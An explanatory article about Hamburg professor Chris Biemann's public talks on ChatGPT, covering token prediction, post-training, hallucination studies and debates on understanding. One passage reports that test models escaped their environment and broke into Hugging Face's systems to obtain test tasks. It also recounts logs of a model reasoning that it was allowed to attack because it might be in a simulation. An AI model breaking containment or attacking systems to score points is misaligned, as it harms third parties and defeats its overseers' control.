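# Chris Biemann on what ChatGPT can and cannot do

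## Who Chris Biemann is and where he has spoken about ChatGPT

Chris Biemann is professor of language technology at Universität Hamburg. He works in the part of computer science that deals with human language, which includes programs that translate, search, sort and, more recently, write text. The best known of these programs is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Since May 2023 Biemann has explained ChatGPT to German audiences, many of them with no training in computer science. His talks cover how the program produces its sentences, what it gets wrong and what may come next.

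### Career and research

Biemann earned his doctorate in computer science at the University of Leipzig in 2007. He worked for Powerset, a startup in San Francisco, stayed for two years after Microsoft bought it in 2008, and later held a junior professorship at the Technical University of Darmstadt. He has been a professor in Hamburg since 2016. Since 2021 he has also directed the House (later Hub) of Computing and Data Science, or HCDS, a university centre that helps researchers in the sciences and humanities use digital methods. He has well over 300 publications, according to *Where do you come from, ChatGPT?* (Paul, 2024).

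Biemann wrote the German textbook *Wissensrohstoff Text* (roughly "Text, the raw material of knowledge") with Gerhard Heyer and Uwe Quasthoff. It introduces text mining, the extraction of information from large collections of text. He has belonged to Hamburg's academy of sciences, the Akademie der Wissenschaften in Hamburg, since 2025, according to its *KI-STE AUF! Wie funktionieren große Sprachmodelle?* (2026), and he leads a long-term project with Ingrid Schröder and Sarah Ihden on the grammar of Middle Low German, the language of the Hanseatic merchants.

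Much of his research is about how a program can learn what words mean from text alone. ScholarLink's *Dr. Chris Biemann*, an undated profile on a site for university applicants, describes his methods as "unsupervised", meaning that nobody labels the examples in advance, and "knowledge-free", meaning that the program gets no dictionary or hand-written grammar. The profile is a weak source, but it fits with Paul listing "semantic processing", the handling of meaning, first among Biemann's research topics.

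Researchers call this approach statistical semantics. For example, a program could count which words appear near each other in several years of German newspapers. *Kaffee* and *Tee* would both appear near words like *trinken*, *Tasse* and *heiß*, so the program would treat them as similar, even though no one has labelled them as drinks. *Bank* would appear near two groups of words, one about parks and sitting and the other about accounts and interest rates, from which the program can infer that it has two senses.

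This bears directly on ChatGPT, because a language model also learns about words from the words around them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a short university feature under Biemann's byline, explains that the system learns from patterns in its training text how sentences are built and what words mean in different contexts. Nobody gives it definitions. Both the older counting methods and the new models therefore assume that text alone contains much of what there is to know about meaning. Biemann has spent his career working with that assumption, so he is well placed to say where it holds and where it fails. The older methods produce a table of neighbouring words that a researcher can look through, whereas *How computers manage to deal with language independently* (2023), from the makers of the podcast Digitalgespräch, calls the behaviour of the newer systems "hardly comprehensible in detail".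 Unlike the older methods, ChatGPT is also not purely unsupervised, because people rate and correct its answers in a later stage of training.

Biemann also works on languages for which little digital text exists. Middle Low German looks like an extreme case, because only a fixed set of documents survives. A system that needs to learn from close to the whole internet is of limited help with such languages.

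### Pub, boat and lecture hall

The table gives his known public appearances on the subject in order, with what remains of each.

| Date | Occasion and place | Audience | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May 2023 | Talk in the series *Wissen vom Fass* ("Knowledge on tap"), Gloria Studio, Hamburg-Eimsbüttel | Pub audience | Announcement |
| 16 May 2023 | *Digitalgespräch*, episode 36 | Podcast listeners | Audio in German, with the makers' summary |
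| 8 June 2023 | University feature on five AI researchers | Readers of the university's website | Text of the feature, with the heading of his interview |
| 20 June 2023 | Lecture, DDLitLab Lecture Series | University members and others, in the room and online | Video and abstract |
| 23 August 2023 | "Lecture for all" on a boat, Bürgerhaus Wilhelmsburg pier | General public | Announcement |
| 25 March 2024 | Video interview on how generative AI works | Mainly students | Video |
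| 23 September 2024 | Academy of Sciences lecture, Universität Hamburg | General public and humanities researchers | Announcement |
| 20 January 2025 | Session 13 of an introductory data science course | Students | Video of 77 minutes and abstract |
| 12 November 2026 (as announced) | Academy of Sciences lecture, Baseler Hof, Hamburg | General public | Announcement |

The notices for Biemann's pub talk, *Wissen vom Fass* (2023), and his boat talk, *Lecture for all* (2023), both use the hook of a pupil who wants ChatGPT to do the homework. The questions in both are whether ChatGPT can be trusted with the job, how it works and why it is so smart. Both also include a joking warning that the AI sometimes gets too creative.

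Inside the university, most of the invitations came from DDLitLab, a project on digital and data skills in teaching. It had good reason to want an explainer. DDLitLab's *genAI community* describes students who did not use the tools, others who were unsure what the rules allowed, and possibly some who used them heavily without knowing how they worked. More than 2,400 students and 400 lecturers took part in the project's yearly surveys from 2023 to 2025. For its video series on generative AI (programs that produce text, images or other material), the team recorded *Wie funktioniert eigentlich generative KI?* ("How does generative AI actually work?") with Biemann (2024). DDLitLab also lists an undated 33-minute podcast episode in which he discusses the technology and what people should not use it for.

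The Academy's audience in September 2024 was more specialised. His lecture opened a three-day conference for people working on the German academies' long-term research programme, which then comprised 125 projects, nearly all dictionaries or scholarly editions. The conference was closed to outsiders, but anyone could register for the lecture. The organisers expanded his usual questions to include one about the cultural heritage that these projects record, as the Akademie der Wissenschaften in Hamburg's press release *Themenkonferenz „KI-Methoden im Akademienprogramm“* (2024) shows.

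Two years later the Academy chose him to open a winter lecture series on "artificial cognitive systems", a term that covers chatbots, robots and AI agents, according to its announcement *Akademievorlesungsreihe zum Thema „Künstliche kognitive Systeme“* (2026). The title of the November lecture, "KI-STE AUF!", is a pun on *KI*, German for AI, and *Kiste auf*, "open the box".

Less of this material is in Biemann's own words than the bylines suggest. The HCDS published most of its notices under the byline "by Chris Biemann", yet they refer to him in the third person. One of them, Biemann's *How computers manage to deal with language independently* (2023), repeats the podcast makers' announcement almost word for word. The byline is therefore poor evidence of authorship, and a press office may have written the striking phrases in the announcements, such as the Academy's remark that language models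 can "understand" human language.

The abstract of the June 2023 lecture, *Where do you come from, ChatGPT?*, is much more likely to be in Biemann's own words, because the university's video portal prints it in quotation marks and it uses "we" as a lecturer would with an audience. In it, Biemann (2023) asks how the field got from simple statistics to artificially intelligent dialogue systems, and which mechanisms, technical conditions and human input were needed to reach the present command of language. He also asks what the models still get wrong and what developments are foreseeable in the next few years. Biemann (2025) asks the same questions in nearly the same words in a data science lecture with the same title.

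The same questions appeared in the Academy's invitation for November 2026, with small changes. "Human input" became "human feedback", and the invitation named two more chatbots alongside ChatGPT: Claude, from the American company Anthropic, and DeepSeek, from a Chinese firm. An abstract made of questions commits its writer to very little, but this one does presuppose that the models make mistakes and that somebody who knows the technology can predict a few years ahead.

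### Who explained ChatGPT in the newspapers

Biemann was one of many participants in the debate about ChatGPT. *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026) counts who else took part in print, based on ten German newspapers and magazines from 1 November 2022 to 1 April 2024. Six were national titles, including *Bild*, *Die Zeit* and *Der Spiegel*, and four were regional. The researchers wanted to test the common complaint that journalists let technology companies set the terms of the discussion about AI.

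They searched a press database for articles about text-generating AI and discarded the irrelevant ones by hand, which left 905. A name-recognition program then extracted every personal name. The team kept only people whom an article quoted, directly or indirectly, about language models, and one coder recorded each speaker's institution, nationality, gender and kind of expertise. They counted 1,247 appearances in 689 articles. Elon Musk accounted for 33 of them and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for 32, but 715 of the roughly 860 people appeared only once.

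The complaint looks exaggerated when appearances are counted by employer. People from companies made 375 appearances and people from scientific institutions made 372, about 30% each, while politicians made 12%. When the researchers count scientists with ties to interested organisations, such as those in corporate laboratories, on the company side, the split becomes 34% to 26%, though the researchers could not establish that every one of these scientists depended on a firm.

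Grouping the speakers by what they knew changes the results more. Lüders and colleagues distinguish "performative" experts, who can build AI applications, from "epistemic" experts, who study and explain how the technology works and what its limits are. "Evaluating" experts, such as ethicists, lawyers and psychologists, judge its consequences. People who only use ChatGPT or are affected by it count as "people concerned", whatever their profession. Of the roughly 730 expert appearances, performative experts made 301, evaluating experts 182 and epistemic experts 150. About four fifths of the performative group came from companies, and nearly all of the epistemic group came from science.

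So practical expertise, most of it from business, appeared twice as often as scientific knowledge of how the technology works. Scientists and company people appeared in equal numbers, but many of the scientists were quoted on other subjects, and only about two in five of the scientists' appearances fell into the epistemic group. Of all 1,247 appearances, about one in eight was by someone with scientific knowledge of how the technology works.

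The proportion didn't improve as the novelty wore off, either. In the first months, the papers mainly quoted people concerned. In April 2023, just after an open letter had called on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, the papers quoted builders and evaluators more than people concerned. From July to September, evaluators were the most quoted experts. Epistemic experts never had a period in which they led.

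I would not lean on the exact figures, one might say, and the researchers themselves do not.

Agreement between coders on the type of expertise was too low to support more than tentative conclusions, and the sample lacks two leading dailies, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. A two-to-one gap would probably remain despite a fair amount of miscoding. The more serious limit is that the study counts speakers without analysing what they say. One of its coding examples quotes Altman calling ChatGPT "incredibly limited". He is coded as an expert in AI development because he runs OpenAI, although a sceptical professor could have given the same warning against hype. A majority of AI developers among the experts therefore does not prove that the coverage was friendly to their companies.

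By these definitions Biemann is an epistemic expert, despite his time at Powerset and Microsoft, because he is a university researcher who explains how language models work. The researchers' model example is Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI and machine learning in Darmstadt, whose position is similar. Six of the nine appearances in the table fall within the seventeen months of the study, so Biemann was offering this kind of explanation while it was scarce in the papers. But he offered it elsewhere, with modest reach. The video portal shows 4,212 views for the June 2023 lecture, 745 for the March 2024 interview and 368 for the data science lecture.

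The Science Media Center Germany, which puts reporters in touch with scientists, lists Biemann as a professor of language technology in its entry *Prof. Dr. Chris Biemann*. But for its August 2026 press briefing on the future of language models, the centre invited Kersting, Jonas Geiping of Tübingen and Biemann's Hamburg colleague Anne Lauscher, according to its transcript, *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026). Lauscher had also written about AI that May for the university's fortnightly series in the *Hamburger Abendblatt*. *To what extent does artificial intelligence discriminate?* (Lauscher, 2026) is about the stereotypes that AI systems pick up from their training data.

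## How ChatGPT produces text, as Biemann explains it

Biemann's shortest published explanation of ChatGPT is one paragraph in the university's June 2023 feature. He starts with large amounts of internet text, split into "tokens", the units that the model reads and writes. The system learns the patterns in which tokens occur and uses them to calculate probabilities for the next token and "generate appropriate responses".

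This summary of a language model is right, except that the feature treats tokens as individual words, when a token is often only part of one. A compound like *Sprachtechnologie* would normally reach the model as several tokens, which is how a fixed vocabulary can cover words that aren't in it. More importantly, the last step omits that a program that continues text plausibly does not automatically answer questions. OpenAI needed a separate round of training to get "appropriate responses" from such a program.

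### From counting words to scoring tokens

In his lectures, Biemann traces this mechanism back to simple statistics. A podcast with him starts earlier, in the mid-twentieth century. Its makers say the first attempts to put language into algorithms failed partly for lack of resources and learning methods, and partly because the theories of the time could not capture meaning systematically.

The simple statistics are easy to reproduce by counting which words follow "France is" in a large collection of text and dividing each count by the total. The resulting probabilities for the next word are already a language model. This method fails with longer contexts because most sequences never occur even in an enormous collection. Hildebrandt (2023), in *Textgenerierende KI in der Hochschulbildung*, puts the vocabulary at 50,257 tokens. That allows about 127 trillion different three-token sequences.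 A collection of 410 billion tokens, the size of the largest part of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3, could contain at most one in 300 of them, and a counting program would have no counts for the rest.

A neural network avoids this problem by treating similar tokens similarly. It represents each token as a list of numbers (12,288 of them, according to Hildebrandt), and training gives similar lists to tokens that fit the same gaps, such as "the _ cat". So far this is statistical semantics again. But an ambiguous word like *Bank* starts with the same list whether the text is about parks or accounts. The network therefore passes the lists through many layers, each of which updates a token's list using the tokens before it. *Bank* ends up with different numbers after *Geld* (money) than after *Park*. Researchers call this type of network a transformer, the T in GPT.

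The models and their training data grew very quickly. According to Socher and Dauner (2023), in *ChatGPT*, the first GPT model of June 2018 had 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and 4.5 gigabytes of training text. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters and more than 570 gigabytes of text, about 1,500 times the parameters and well over 100 times the text in less than two years. OpenAI published neither figure for GPT-4 in March 2023.

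The podcast's makers also mention training on "nearly the entire internet", which overstates what GPT-3 was trained on. Its developers selected the training text, which would fit on a laptop. A filtered crawl of the web contained 410 billion tokens and supplied 60% of the training examples, though training used less than half of those tokens. WebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, was less than a twentieth of the crawl's size but supplied 22% of the examples. So human judgement about what counts as good text shaped the model well before anyone rated its answers.

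### One token at a time

At the end of all its layers, the network produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. Universität Kassel's *Generative KI in der Softwaretechnik* (2024) illustrates this with a vocabulary of only five tokens and the scores 3.23, −7.1, 5.57, 0.39 and 2.4. The third token is the most likely to come next. But these are not yet probabilities, since one of them is negative and they do not add up to 1. A function called softmax converts them:

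pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, n is the size of the vocabulary and e is about 2.718. Raising e to the power of each score makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1. In the Kassel example, the third token has a probability of about 87%.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the only possible next tokens are "Paris", with a score of 4, "Lyon", with 2, and "beautiful", with 1. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by the total gives "Paris" a probability of about 84%, "Lyon" 11% and "beautiful" 4%. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would leave them the same.

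The program now draws one token at random with these odds. About five times in six it draws "Paris", appends it, and uses the longer text as the input for the next round. After "The capital of France is Paris" the network computes a fresh set of scores, in which a full stop probably ranks high. The loop runs until the program draws a special token that marks the end of the answer. If it had drawn "beautiful" instead, the sentence would have had to continue from there, perhaps with "in spring", because the basic loop has no step for deleting a word. And about one draw in nine would produce "Lyon", which is fluent and false. (A real model would be far surer of Paris than this invented example.)

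Developers can adjust the odds with a setting called temperature, by which the program divides every score before it applies softmax.

| Token | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 98% | 84% | 63% |
| Lyon | 2 | 2% | 11% | 23% |
| beautiful | 1 | 0.2% | 4% | 14% |

A higher temperature makes the tokens' probabilities more even and the text more varied, while a temperature close to zero makes the program pick the most likely token nearly every time. The tokens' ranking by probability stays the same. The random draw is one reason ChatGPT can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Universität Hamburg's *gKI Kurz-Input und Experten-Video*, a 15-minute teaching unit built around Biemann's video interview, lists "probability-based word choice" among its topics.

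### Where the assistant comes from

The scores come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. If the passage in the example continues with "Paris", the model's error is the negative logarithm of 0.84, or 0.17. If it continues with "beautiful", the error is 3.17. After each batch of text, an algorithm changes the parameters slightly so that the tokens that came next would have scored higher and the others lower. GPT-3's pretraining covered about 300 billion tokens.

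The computational linguist Hinrich Schütze told a Science Media Center (2023) press briefing that the basic technique was not really new and that it always just predicts the next word, "ganz stupide" (quite mindlessly). He also called the task "AI complete", a term for problems that are as hard as artificial intelligence as a whole. The two remarks are compatible because the procedure is mindless, but the text it has to predict includes arithmetic, legal argument and working computer programs. A model that reliably predicts what follows "17 × 24 =" has to get the multiplication right somehow.

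Pretraining gives ChatGPT its grammar, its languages, most of its factual knowledge and many of its stereotypes, but it does not turn the model into an assistant. A model that has only been pretrained may continue "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Spain?", because the web contains many quizzes.

Post-training changes that. For the first ChatGPT, people wrote example conversations, and the developers trained the language model on them, token by token as before. Then people ranked several answers to the same request. A second model learned to predict their rankings, and the developers used it to adjust the language model so that answers predicted to rank highly became more probable. This technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is probably a large part of what Biemann means by "human input", especially since his 2026 invitation has "human feedback"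 in the same place.

ChatGPT answers the question, keeps a polite tone and refuses some requests mainly because of this second stage. At the August 2026 briefing of the Science Media Center Germany, Anne Lauscher said that such training blocks dangerous requests and also teaches the model to favour the better of two harmless answers. She added that it fails on requests unlike those in the training, including ones in other languages.

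Jonas Geiping explained why at the same briefing. Developers cannot write a rule directly into a neural network, so they train it on many examples and hope that the behaviour carries over to new situations. Kristian Kersting partly disagreed. His group has worked on turning particular activations inside a network up or down according to logical rules, and he warned against declaring things impossible in such a fast-moving field. Lauscher, who also works on such methods, said they have measurable effects but are brittle. As an example of far-reaching side effects, she said that training a model on insecure program code can make it produce racist text.

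### What next-word prediction leaves out in 2026

According to the Hamburg teaching unit, information about generative AI goes out of date quickly, so lecturers should check the video before showing it. Such a check would find little to update in the explanation of how tokens are drawn. A chatbot in 2026 still computes scores, draws a token, appends it and starts again, and it produces computer programs and search requests in the same way as small talk. Geiping remarked that even systems that work alone for days are only language models.

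The word "predicts" is less accurate than it used to be. In pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in an existing text and is right or wrong. Geiping said that over the past two years developers have added far more reinforcement learning on test tasks, where the model has no text to predict. In the 17 × 24 example, the model might write eight attempts at a solution, and a program would check whether each ends in 408. If three do, the training makes the tokens in those three attempts more probable and the tokens in the other five less probable. A token's high probability then reflects both what people tend to write next and what has tended to lead to a solved task.

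Geiping credited this method with taking models from being unable to do mathematics to handling it at university level. It still depends on pretraining, since a model that never produces 408 gives the checking program nothing to reward. The June 2023 account does not include the method, and could hardly have done so, because OpenAI released o1, its first model of this type, in September 2024.

The training also changed how much a model writes before it answers. An attempt that starts with 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 is more likely to end in 408 than one that gives an answer immediately, so the training favours writing out the steps. Each step becomes part of the input for the next token. If the model writes a thousand tokens of notes, it makes a thousand more passes through the network before the answer begins, and it can correct mistakes along the way. The program still cannot delete "Lyon",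 but it can now write afterwards that this was wrong, often in text the user never sees.

The model's input can also include text it did not write, such as web search results. To search the web, the model produces tokens in a fixed format that ordinary software recognises as a request. The software runs the search and adds the results to the input, and the model continues from there. The results matter little for a question about the capital of France, but an answer about yesterday's election depends almost entirely on them, because pretraining ended before the election. Biemann's March 2024 interview already covered newer GPT models that give their sources, so by then his explanation went beyond the predictor alone.

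Lauscher wants to keep the terms "language model" and "agent" apart. The language model is the core of an agent, a larger system that also has tools, a task, perhaps internet access, and the ability to call on other agents. Companies also add filters that check requests and answers, so a refusal may come from a filter rather than from the model's own probabilities. The Akademie der Wissenschaften in Hamburg was precise on this point when it announced that Biemann would explain the language models "behind" ChatGPT or Claude.

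The old formula leaves out a lot, as became clear in the summer of 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing got out of their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Geiping said they did so mainly to get at test tasks, and he attributed this to what the models were "motivated" to do. Kersting objected to the word, saying that models have no interests of their own and that in some of the recent cases the developers had lowered the safeguards and told the model to try to get out. Geiping was willing to speak instead of intermediate goals on the way to solving the task, and he thought the choice of word mattered little for describing what the systems do.

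Kersting's point about the safeguards is fair, but it does not explain why a text predictor should be so persistent, whereas Geiping's account of the training does. He described logs from Britain's AI safety institute in which a model first wrote that it was probably in a simulation and so allowed to attack. It then wrote that this looked like the real internet, and then that it could get points for continuing, which it did.

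## Why fluent answers can be false

In the invented example about the capital of France, about one draw in nine gave "Lyon", in a sentence as well formed as the true one. Researchers call a model's statement a hallucination when it is fluent and plausible but false or invented. Two talk notices under Biemann's name give this as the reason to doubt the AI's homework. According to the notice for the pub talk, the AI "phantasizes", and according to the one for the boat talk, its "creative horses" sometimes run wild.

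A press officer may have written either phrase, as well as the "seemingly limitless knowledge" that Paul credited to the models in 2024 and the Akademie der Wissenschaften in Hamburg credited to them again in 2026. The plainer lecture abstracts of June 2023 and January 2025 include a question about what the models "still" (*noch*) get wrong, which suggests that Biemann expected at least some of the errors to go away.

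ChatGPT computes scores and draws tokens in the same way for a true sentence and a false one, and the result depends on how strongly its training favored a particular next token. "Phantasizes" is a fair description of what users see, but it is slightly off as an explanation because it suggests that the program normally reports facts and occasionally switches to making things up.

### A date for everyone

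Goethe's date of birth, 28 August 1749, appears many times in the training text and is nearly always the same. After "Goethe was born on", "28" therefore scores far above any other day, and the model is very unlikely to draw a wrong one. By contrast, the birthday of Jutta Brandt, an invented organ builder from Celle, appeared once in a parish newsletter, or never. The model has still learned that a day, a month and a year come next, and that someone who was building organs in the 1990s was probably born around 1950. But it has not learned which day, and if all 365 dates are about equally probable, each has a probability of 0.27%.

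The program still picks a date. "I don't know" is a very unlikely continuation, because people who write biographies leave the sentence out when they lack the date. Nearly all of the probability therefore goes to dates. The chosen date is wrong 364 times out of 365, but the finished sentence looks just like the one about Goethe.

*Interdisciplinary perspective advances AI* (2023), a University of Stuttgart interview with the computational linguist Jonas Kuhn, mentions "astonishingly eloquent answers". Eloquence is easier for a model to learn than a fact like Brandt's birthday, because every German sentence in the training text helps it to write good German, while only the parish newsletter helps it to get the birthday right.

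A lower temperature would not help. The program would pick whichever date happens to score highest, perhaps 1 January, and give the same wrong date every time, which would make the error look more trustworthy.

The network's probabilities do differ between the two cases, with one date near 100% for Goethe and a flat spread for Brandt, but the user sees only the date that the program drew. A crude way to make the spread visible is to ask the same question several times in separate conversations. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025) do this at the start of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's own birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. (Had the three dates agreed, that would have proved less, since a widespread mistake also comes out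 the same each time.)

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, also tried to calculate how often this has to happen. They start with an easier task, sorting given statements into valid and invalid ones. A model that gave high probabilities only to valid statements could also sort them, by accepting those with a probability above a threshold. So if sorting is hard, writing must be hard too. They prove that the error rate in generated text is at least about twice the error rate in sorting, minus correction terms that should be small after normal pretraining.

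Birthdays are hard to sort because no pattern connects a name with a date. For such facts, the team uses Alan Turing's idea for estimating how much remains unseen. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be new.

Suppose the training text mentions people's birthdays 10,000 times, and 2,000 of those mentions are the only one for that person. Then about one in five further mentions would concern a person whose birthday is not in the text at all. For these people, the model can only guess among 365 dates. If it always answers, it will get at least about 20% of such birthday questions wrong. A bigger network trained on the same text would have the same problem.

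The result applies only to arbitrary facts, not to spelling or arithmetic, where there are patterns to learn. It also assumes a model that has only been pretrained and always gives an answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, and "I don't know" for everything else, would never hallucinate. Developers could use post-training to teach a model when to decline, yet models still invent things.

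### What a guess is worth

Their answer is that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that is 50% likely to be right scores 0.5 points on average, against 0 for abstaining. Even a blind guess at Brandt's birthday scores slightly more on average than "I don't know". If each error loses 3 points, the 50% guess scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, so abstaining is better. With a penalty of k points, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above k/(k + 1), which is 75% when k is 3.

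| Response | Average score without a penalty | Average score with 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|
| Blind draw of a birthday (0.27% likely to be right) | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| Guess, 50% likely to be right | 0.5 | −1 |
| Guess, 75% likely to be right | 0.75 | 0 |
| Guess, 90% likely to be right | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave even partial credit for admitting uncertainty. They would rather change how these tests are scored and state the penalty for wrong answers in the question than add another hallucination test, because developers compete on the well-known ones. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can create the same incentive to guess. In the 17 × 24 example, a program that rewards only attempts ending in 408 gives no reward for either "407" or "I don't know".

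Alongside the paper, in September 2025, OpenAI published results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one correct answer each, which the models had to answer without searching the web. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75% and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and declined 52%. A ranking by correct answers puts o4-mini ahead, although a user who believed every answer would end up with nearly three times as many false beliefs from it. With one point per correct answer and three off per error, o4-mini would score −201 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −56, so even the more cautious model answered far too often by that standard.

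The comparison supports the claim that developers can make chatbots more honest by having them answer fewer questions, with little loss of accuracy. New scoring rules may not be enough to make developers do this. A company whose chatbot declines half of all factual questions has to consider its customers as well as its rankings, and many customers probably prefer a confident answer, at least until it turns out to be wrong.

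### Errors with all the facts at hand

A model can also make mistakes when the question contains everything needed to answer it. Michael Hahn, a computational linguist in Saarbrücken, believes he knows why such capable models still make remarkable mistakes, according to Saarland University's *KI-Modelle à la ChatGPT machen trotz ihrer enormen Qualitäten noch bemerkenswerte Fehler* (2026). In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), he and Mark Rofin looked for causes in the transformer itself by studying tasks in which changing any single part of the input changes the answer.

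Their standard example is whether a row of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. The row 1011 contains three, so the answer is no, and changing any one of the four digits makes it yes. A transformer can in principle compute this, but Hahn and Rofin proved that for long rows, a slight change to the parameter settings that do so spoils the result. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps, so it tends to miss these settings and produce a network whose output depends on only a few parts of the input.

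Writing out the steps makes the task much easier. If the model notes "odd" or "even" after each digit, each note depends only on the previous note and the next digit. This is one reason the long working notes of newer models help with counting and logic. They help far less with Brandt's birthday, because reasoning steps can't produce a date that was never in the text.

### What search changes

The obvious remedy for missing facts is to look them up. By December 2023 the computer scientist Wolfgang Nejdl was recommending this to librarians in a talk titled *Warum auch ein großes Sprachmodell Dinge nachschlagen sollte* ("Why even a large language model should look things up"). Nejdl (2023) complained that the models made false statements with great confidence, that their knowledge stopped at the end of training, and that they invented references. He cited a study that asked for five sources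 on each of 50 questions from ten fields and found that 72.5% of the citations from GPT-3.5 were fictitious.

References have the same problem as birthdays, several times over, because the author, title, journal and year are each easy to make plausible but must also belong together. Readers were soon bringing public and academic librarians more and more lists of untraceable titles compiled with ChatGPT, according to *Recherchieren mit ChatGPT?* (2024).

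When software puts a suitable document into the model's input, the model can take the date or title from there, and it matters much less how rare the fact was in the training text. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA*, Alushi, Strich, Biemann and colleagues (2026) object that most studies test each method in isolation and mainly on single questions. Conversations are harder because a follow-up like "And when did she die?" is useless as a search request until the system has worked out who "she" is.

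According to OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, GPT-5-thinking gave wrong answers to 40% of SimpleQA questions without web access. With web access, and on requests typical of ChatGPT's users, 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major factual error, compared with 22% for its predecessor o3. Search does not account for all of the difference between 40% and 4.8%, because SimpleQA consists of questions chosen because earlier models got them wrong, and most people ask easier ones.

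Journalists who checked the answers themselves found more problems. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had 22 public broadcasters, including ARD and ZDF, rate about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31%, and major problems of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. Broadcasters have an interest in such a result, and a "significant problem" need not be a false statement, so the 20% is the better figure to compare with OpenAI's. News is also a hard case, because the facts change while old articles stay online.

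All of these measurements were made in 2025 on models that have since been replaced, so they are a poor guide to the exact error rate in December 2026. The difference between a model answering from its parameters and one given a good document should last longer, because it comes from where the model gets its information.

### The warnings of 2023, three years on

The warnings about outdated knowledge and invented references now apply mainly to a model used without search. With search on, a chatbot is more likely to cite a real page that doesn't support its claim than to invent a reference. This error is harder to catch because someone has to open the page and read it, not just look up the title in a library catalogue.

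Vera Schmitt of TU Berlin went further in an article by BR24, the Bavarian broadcaster's news service. According to the summary in XplaiNLP's *Interview with BR*, she explained that chatbots are fundamentally unreliable for fact-checking because their makers designed them to generate probable text, not to verify anything. This is right about pretraining but too broad for a system that searches, compares documents and quotes them. It is still a good reason to look at the documents before accepting such a system's "true" or "false".

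Current chatbots are fairly reliable for homework such as a summary of *Faust* or a page of quadratic equations, and probably make fewer mistakes than the pupil would. Biemann's doubt still applies to an essay on the history of the pupil's own village, or to one that needs exact quotations with page numbers. The training data for such essays is thin and a search may find nothing, but the chatbot still writes just as fluently. A pupil who used the chatbot because they had not read the book is also badly placed to notice the mistakes.

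## Whether the models understand language, and how far they would improve

A chatbot that writes a sound summary of *Faust* seems to understand the play. The texts accompanying Biemann's talks differ on whether to say that language models understand language. In May 2023, the makers of his podcast episode wrote that assistants built on the new models produce output "as if they actually mastered language themselves". In September 2024, Paul announced Biemann's Academy lecture and wrote, without that qualification, that the models can understand human language.

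Neither sentence appears to be Biemann's own. In the June 2023 feature under his byline, Biemann explains that ChatGPT was trained to "understand and respond to" input. "Understand" here means processing a request well enough to answer it. The feature also uses the phrase "natural language understanding", which is the established name for a branch of research. A program that finds a train after someone types "I need to be in Kiel by nine" belongs to that branch, however it works internally.

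The abstract of Biemann's January 2025 lecture is a better guide to his own choice of words. In it, he credits the models with *Sprachkompetenz auf hohem Niveau*, a high level of language competence. He also writes of "(künstlich) intelligenten" dialogue systems, with the German for "artificially" in brackets, so the phrase can be read as either "intelligent" or "artificially intelligent". Language competence is a skill that a program can have without any inner picture of what the words refer to, and certainly without consciousness. None of these texts attributes either to the models.

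People who argue about understanding often mean different things by it. University of Passau's *Machines with a pinch of common sense?* describes a robot with a language model that sits at a kitchen table and passes the salt when asked. The linguist Johann-Mattis List says the robot did not understand the request, and his colleague Christian Bentz says it did. If understanding means using language correctly, the robot understood, because it responded to the request by passing the salt. If it means having an internal model that connects "salt" with the shaker, somebody would have to look inside the program to find out. If it means conscious comprehension, the robot's behavior cannot settle the question.

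### Football from match reports

Sceptics often call a language model a "stochastic parrot". Bender, Gebru and colleagues coined the phrase in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) for a program that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Jonas Kuhn explained the term to the University of Stuttgart in March 2023, but he thought such models learn quite a lot. From millions of match reports, a model learns that midfielders hit crosses, centre backs prevent goals and strikers wait in the penalty area. It builds internal representations during training and refines them wherever this improves its predictions.

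Kuhn added that people learn much the same way. He said he knows nothing about seafaring, but after reading enough of *Moby Dick* he could join a conversation about what a chief mate does. His example is a good argument that learning from text alone can count as learning.

Kuhn's own objection was about what words refer to. He asked ChatGPT the way from the koala enclosure to the exit of Nuremberg Zoo, which has no koalas, and got directions in five steps. The chatbot apologises when a user complains about such an answer, but Kuhn considered the apology a learned pattern of conversation. A person can step back from the wording and ask what the two speakers are talking about. Kuhn believed that systems that cannot separate language from a non-linguistic level will always fail at some point.

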